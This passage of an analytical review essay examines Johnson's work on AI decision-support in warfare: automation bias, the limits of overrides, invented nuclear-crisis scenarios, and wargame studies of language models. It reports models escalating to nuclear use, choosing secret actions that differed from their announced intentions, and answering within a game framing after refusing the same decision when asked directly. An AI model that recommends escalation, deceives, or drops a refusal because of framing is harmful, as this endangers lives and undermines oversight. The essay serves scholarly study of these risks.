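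Johnson also asks whose ethics engineers would code. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, want shared norms that still respect different values around the world, but agreement is hard to find even among cadets in one country. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US military cadets a fictional dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians but losing six million soldiers to saving all the soldiers but losing four million civilians. Before receiving any advice, 61 per cent chose a compromise, and the rest split almost evenly between the two extremes.

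The cadets had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. The adviser now recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 48.8 per cent of the robot group changed their choice, against 47.6 per cent of the human group. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. Few said they were simply obeying, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice just because they thought again. Even so, cadets gave a machine's moral advice about as much weight as a person's.

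None of this refutes Arkin, because many people would accept some confusion over blame if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Johnson also weakens his reply by recommending, in *Finding AI Faces*, that designers build "human" ethical principles into AI systems. He can hold both positions only if those principles inform a person who still makes the decision.

Sparrow and Henschke doubt that humans will stay in charge. They reason that AI is improving faster at mental tasks than robots are at moving over rough ground and handling objects, so armies will have machines plan and humans do the physical work. In these teams, which they call "minotaurs", soldiers would carry out a machine's plan with little chance to judge it.

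The machine still could not be blamed for a decision. In *AI and the future of IR*, the political theorist Toni Erskine (2024) distinguishes the moral agency of human beings, of institutions such as states, and of "synthetic" agents such as intelligent machines. A moral agent must be able to reflect on what it ought to do and act on its conclusion. Erskine holds that present machines lack this capacity even when they can pursue goals, so people cannot hand their moral duties to them.

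### Does "strategic actor" mislead?

Erskine's distinction is relevant to Johnson's vocabulary. Johnson warns against describing machines in human terms, but he calls AI a strategic actor and, in the title of his book, a commander. "Actor" can be harmless, since scholars of international relations call states actors without supposing that states have feelings. "Commander" is riskier, because a commander is responsible for what subordinates do.

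Calling a system an "AI commander" probably does little to increase trust, given how little a humanoid body added in Holbrook's experiment. The title could do more harm after a failure, when a ministry might find it convenient to blame the "AI commander" for a decision that officials made when they bought the system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) offers a safer term, "distributed agency", for decisions that people and machines shape together. This term fits Johnson's central case, in which software steers a choice that a human formally makes, without giving the software a military rank.

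### Safeguards and the limits of an override

Johnson's early remedies were general. He added fail-safes against unintended use to the testing, protocols and limits on machine authority in the European Leadership Network article. In *Finding AI Faces* he also proposed training against complacency, lessons on the risks and benefits of anthropomorphism, and regulation of the interfaces through which soldiers use AI. The West Point result gives some support for training, though it can't show that the academy's courses caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to make such courses thorough, because people with a little knowledge were the most willing to follow the algorithm.

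In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, published in January 2026, Johnson makes a more specific proposal that designers of decision-support systems draw on three ethical traditions. Virtue ethics is based on what a person of good character would do, deontology on duties and prohibitions, and consequentialism on comparing outcomes. He describes the duties as "constraints", which suggests that they limit what good outcomes can justify. In the cadets' dilemma, a duty not to kill civilians deliberately would rule out the option with the fewest deaths.

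The article's practical measures include mandatory override mechanisms, training for particular contexts, and "trust calibration" (matching a user's trust to a system's actual reliability). In a related conference paper from June 2026, Johnson adds a log of dissent and a record that investigators can audit.

An override works only if the user sees a reason to use it. Holbrook's participants made the final choice in every round, so they could always override the robot, but they usually gave way to it. They did so even though they had committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, a safeguard many designers would recommend. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control a system.

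*The Triage Trap*, a January 2026 article in War on the Rocks, describes systems that filter out some options before the commander sees them. If the software never shows a second route for a convoy, even an alert commander cannot override the omission.

Speed makes the problem worse. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who gave an assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and said in the same statement that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. They also report that, with AI, 20 people in one US Army corps did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. That leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

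An override therefore needs other measures to support it. A second officer could review a sample of decisions using information that has not passed through the same software, and commanders could check whether anyone ever uses the override. Johnson's dissent log would help here, because a unit that approves a thousand recommendations and records no disagreement probably has a problem. These measures all take time, which armed forces hope to save by buying the software.

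Current rules barely address Johnson's main concern. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets.

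International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Even a binding treaty would do little about the AI commander problem if it covered only weapons that attack on their own, because an officer could still approve every strike on the advice of unregulated software.

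## Nuclear crises and the use of invented scenarios

Advice from unreliable software could do the most harm in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Johnson explains the danger using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of the "threat that leaves something to chance".

### How brinkmanship works

When two states can destroy each other, neither can convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would mean its own destruction. But either can convincingly threaten a smaller step that might get out of hand, such as sending warships to break a blockade. In this kind of contest, which strategists call brinkmanship, each step raises the risk of war for both sides until one finds the risk too high and yields.

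It works as bargaining only if leaders have some idea of the risk they are running. Suppose one government would accept a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war to keep an island, and its rival would accept 5 per cent to take it. As the danger grows, the first government should give way somewhere above 2 per cent. But if faulty warning software has already raised the real danger to 10 per cent, both governments are unknowingly running a risk that neither would accept.

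Johnson's 2023 article on brinkmanship is largely about such hidden risks. He accepts that AI can give commanders a clearer view of the battlefield and seemingly more time to think. But it also speeds up the fighting, which takes that time away. Leaders in a crisis have to show both that they are willing to fight and that they are holding back, and he expects the second message to be missed at that speed.

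Machines also reduce leaders' control over events, but not leaders' belief that they have control. Johnson points out that people tend to overrate their own control and to see an adversary as more disciplined and centralised than it is. Leaders can therefore mistake a drone's malfunction for something the enemy's government ordered. Automated social media accounts can also spread falsehoods that inflame the public and make it harder for leaders to compromise. Johnson concludes that these dangers outweigh any gain a state could hope for from brinkmanship. He accepts, however, that a leader might lose less face by backing down from a danger that nobody controls than from a test of nerve.

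The extreme case is a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, as some fear Perimetr, a Soviet-era system for automatic retaliation, could do. Such a machine might deter well, because an enemy could not hope that a human would lose their nerve. It could also start a war over a false alarm, with nobody able to stop it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Johnson's argument therefore matters more for advisory software and conventional forces than for automatic launch.

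Johnson admits that the argument is "mostly deductive", since there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. He tries to make up for this with invented scenarios.

### The Taiwan Strait in 2027

The best known of these scenarios is in Johnson's European Leadership Network article. In it, China invades Taiwan, and the fighting ends with the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The table shows who or what makes each decision.

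| Event | Who or what decides | Does it depend on delegation to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | President Xi | No |
| Drones that are low on power and out of contact get a warning about a US carrier group and engage it | The drone swarm | Yes |
| The carrier sends out decoys and fires on approaching torpedo drones | Unclear: its defences detect the swarm, but Johnson does not say who gives the order | Possibly |
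| A B-21 bomber sets out to strike the Yulin naval base, home of China's nuclear submarines | The Pentagon | No |
| The bomber's escort drones receive their weapons, timing and tactics | "R2-D2", the targeting software | Partly, since humans approved the list of targets |
| China strikes US forces and bases in Japan and Guam | Beijing | No |
| China sets off a nuclear explosion at high altitude off Hawaii, to disable electronics | Beijing | No |

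Only the swarm's attack requires a machine to act alone. If a submarine captain had lost contact with headquarters and attacked the carrier out of fear, the rest of the story could have unfolded the same way. The targeting software affects how the American strike happens, not whether it happens. People make the decisions that turn the war nuclear. The Pentagon chooses a target that Beijing is bound to see as part of its nuclear deterrent, and Beijing responds with a nuclear "signal" that Washington cannot be expected to read as restraint. Johnson himself blames the outcome on each side's ignorance of the other's signals, red lines and procedures.

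The scenario is therefore weak evidence that machines will take over command. It better illustrates how a machine's behaviour can mislead an adversary, since Washington responds to the swarm's attack as if Beijing had ordered it. Even the swarm's ability to attack depends on a human choice, because somebody must have allowed drones that lose contact to keep fighting. A rule requiring them to return to base would have interrupted the sequence of events.

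It is unclear whether *The AI Commander* uses this scenario. In an endorsement of the book, Panwar mentions "creatively framed scenarios" but does not identify them. Ten months after the book was published, Johnson reused the story, with the date moved to 2030, in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024). He cites the European Leadership Network article as the story's source and cites the book only on other points.

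### Future counterfactuals

Johnson set out the method behind these stories in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022). A historical counterfactual changes a past event, for instance by letting Archduke Franz Ferdinand survive in 1914, and traces what might have followed. A future counterfactual, an idea Johnson takes from the political scientist Steven Weber, starts with an invented future event and traces what might follow.

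To be plausible, such a scenario must have a clear cause, a clear outcome and a believable link at every stage between them. It should fit established facts and theories, and use technology that exists or is close to existing. It should cover a short period, because each extra link gives events another chance to turn out differently. Its author should say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Johnson gives no probabilities, because he thinks statistics are a very crude guide to events as rare and complex as nuclear war.

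Invented scenarios are meant to correct hindsight bias and overconfidence. Hindsight bias makes past events look inevitable. Johnson notes that people in 1913 would have judged the chances of avoiding a great war very differently from people today. Leaders who know that past crises ended without nuclear war may also become overconfident, crediting their own skill for what was partly luck, and a detailed story of failure can shake that confidence.

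Johnson acknowledges that vivid, specific descriptions make an event seem more probable, and he wants scenarios to put this bias to good use. That may help planners imagine more possibilities, but it can also leave them as overconfident in predicting disaster as they used to be in assuming safety.

Johnson proposes in his articles that AI could help build thought experiments like those Shanahan praised. He suggests using machine-learning simulations to look for the combinations of conditions in which a "perfect storm" might form. A simulation of the Taiwan story could vary the drones' instructions or the American choice of target thousands of times and record which changes prevent the war. That would be more informative than a single plot, though the results would still depend on the assumptions people built into the simulation.

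### Can a scenario test a theory?

An author who invents a war also chooses how it ends, so the ending cannot confirm the author's theory. Johnson's 2022 article has this problem. It contains three invented US–China crises: an American cyber intrusion that China mistakes for the start of an attack, a third party's attack on both sides' warning satellites, and Russian disinformation about Chinese missiles. Johnson concludes that each one supports his hypothesis that new technology makes nuclear rivals more likely to use force in ways that could escalate. He reasons that the events would have been impossible or unlikely without the technology, but that is true only because he made the plots depend on it.

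In 2024 Johnson answered that his scenarios "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind a theory. This is a reasonable defence, because one believable story can expose a flaw in a reassuring assumption. But he goes beyond it in the same article, writing that the scenarios support his preferred theory and expand the evidence for it, although he lists "non-falsifiable hypotheses" among the method's weaknesses. He also says in a note that commanders might have gained time and averted one of his fictional wars. If both endings are plausible, the scenario can't show which is more likely.

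Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and points to the political difficulty of deciding to use them, which scenarios tend to leave out. Johnson's Taiwan story fits that criticism, because Beijing uses a nuclear weapon within a sentence, with no debate among its leaders. In his defence, Johnson cites a 2022 wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which suggested that China might carry out a limited nuclear demonstration despite its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

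### Small wars and a "flash war"

In the 2024 article, Johnson wants to test Glenn Snyder's stability–instability paradox. Snyder argued that nuclear weapons deter total war but may encourage smaller conflicts. On the usual interpretation, which Johnson calls the red-line model, states feel safe fighting small wars because fear of nuclear retaliation limits escalation. Johnson prefers the brinkmanship model, in which no limit is reliable and states gain leverage because a small war might grow.

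The article's other scenario, a "flash war" in 2030, fits the AI commander problem better than the story about drones. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an unmanned Chinese surveillance vessel. At 07:20 an American advisory system classifies Chinese military movements as a threat and recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber. China's system then warns of an American attack and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders agree at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

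In Johnson's scenario, neither side uses fully autonomous weapons against the other, and leaders approve the decisive steps. But the plot depends on those leaders being remarkably passive. Johnson writes that the Americans designed their system for "non-lethal areas" such as logistics, yet nobody in Washington objects when it proposes a nuclear attack.

Johnson argues that better warning systems would not make nuclear crises safer, using an analogy from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Two drivers racing towards each other in a game of chicken are no safer with better brakes, because they will drive faster to frighten each other just as much. In the same way, Johnson expects states with better AI to take bigger risks. This is possible, but it assumes that leaders want a fixed amount of danger, and some would surely prefer less.

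### Synthetic foresight

In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), Johnson turns from AI's recommendations to its effect on what people imagine. Generative AI can produce a detailed, persuasive picture of what an enemy intends and how a crisis will develop. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and worries that leaders will mistake an exploration of possible futures for a prediction.

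Johnson identifies three risks. Planners who keep seeing simulated nuclear wars may come to regard them as normal. Software may label an ambiguous act as hostile and give that label a high confidence score. And when one side prepares for the war its software has forecast, the other may take the preparations as proof that an attack is coming.

Johnson illustrates the last of these with a crisis set in 2028. An American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa, so US forces raise their alert level. In response, China's system estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire then raises its own estimate to 95 per cent. The estimate has risen because China reacted to the American alert, which does not show that Starfire was right initially. An analyst who could identify which evidence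 the alert had produced would have good reason to distrust the new figure.

Johnson developed these scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and other language models, partly to see how such models portray a nuclear crisis. He suspects that the models lean towards escalation because scholars have written much more about wars than about crises that ended quietly. This is plausible, but it counts against a proposal in his 2024 article to train algorithms on realistic fiction about future wars. Unless many of those stories ended in peace, the training could strengthen the bias he now warns about.

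### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments have begun to provide evidence that invented scenarios cannot. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations in wargames. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and made different choices when the researchers changed the scenario.

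Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

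Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

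GPT-5.2 seldom reached the nuclear threshold in games without a deadline and lost every match against the other models, but in games with a deadline it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Payne's deadlines made defeat final on a known turn, which gave a losing player a reason to gamble. They didn't make the models tired or give them less time to reason, so the result doesn't confirm Johnson's fears about time pressure. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The briefings may have encouraged aggression too, since they described one leader as unpredictable and included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

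In a test closer to advice, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and was also the most likely to advise no escalation. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because his models played a game, which gave them many chances to escalate and an opponent to beat.

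The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models favoured nuclear options most when they were advising North Korea. The language of the question can matter too. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An official who asks such a model only once could easily mistake a chance answer for a considered judgment.

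Touchent's study also suggests caution in using games to predict what models would do in a real crisis. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game might therefore refuse to recommend a strike to a real official.

These experiments can show what advice a model might give and how easily that advice changes, but not what a leader would do with it, because the models were not advising a human. A real leader has other advisers, can ask for alternatives and has to live with the consequences. The models' forecasts may be more relevant than their moves, because leaders are more likely to ask software what an enemy will do than to let it choose for them. In one of Payne's games, Gemini predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would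 stick to conventional forces because it had so often held back before, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack.

The damage from such a forecast would depend partly on who receives it. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat the same machine advice differently from leaders attached to a doctrine. Johnson's article on synthetic foresight also mentions a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which people did receive advice from AI. They took longer to decide because they examined the reasoning behind its recommendations. This is the opposite of what happens in Johnson's flash war, although delay also has dangers in a crisis.
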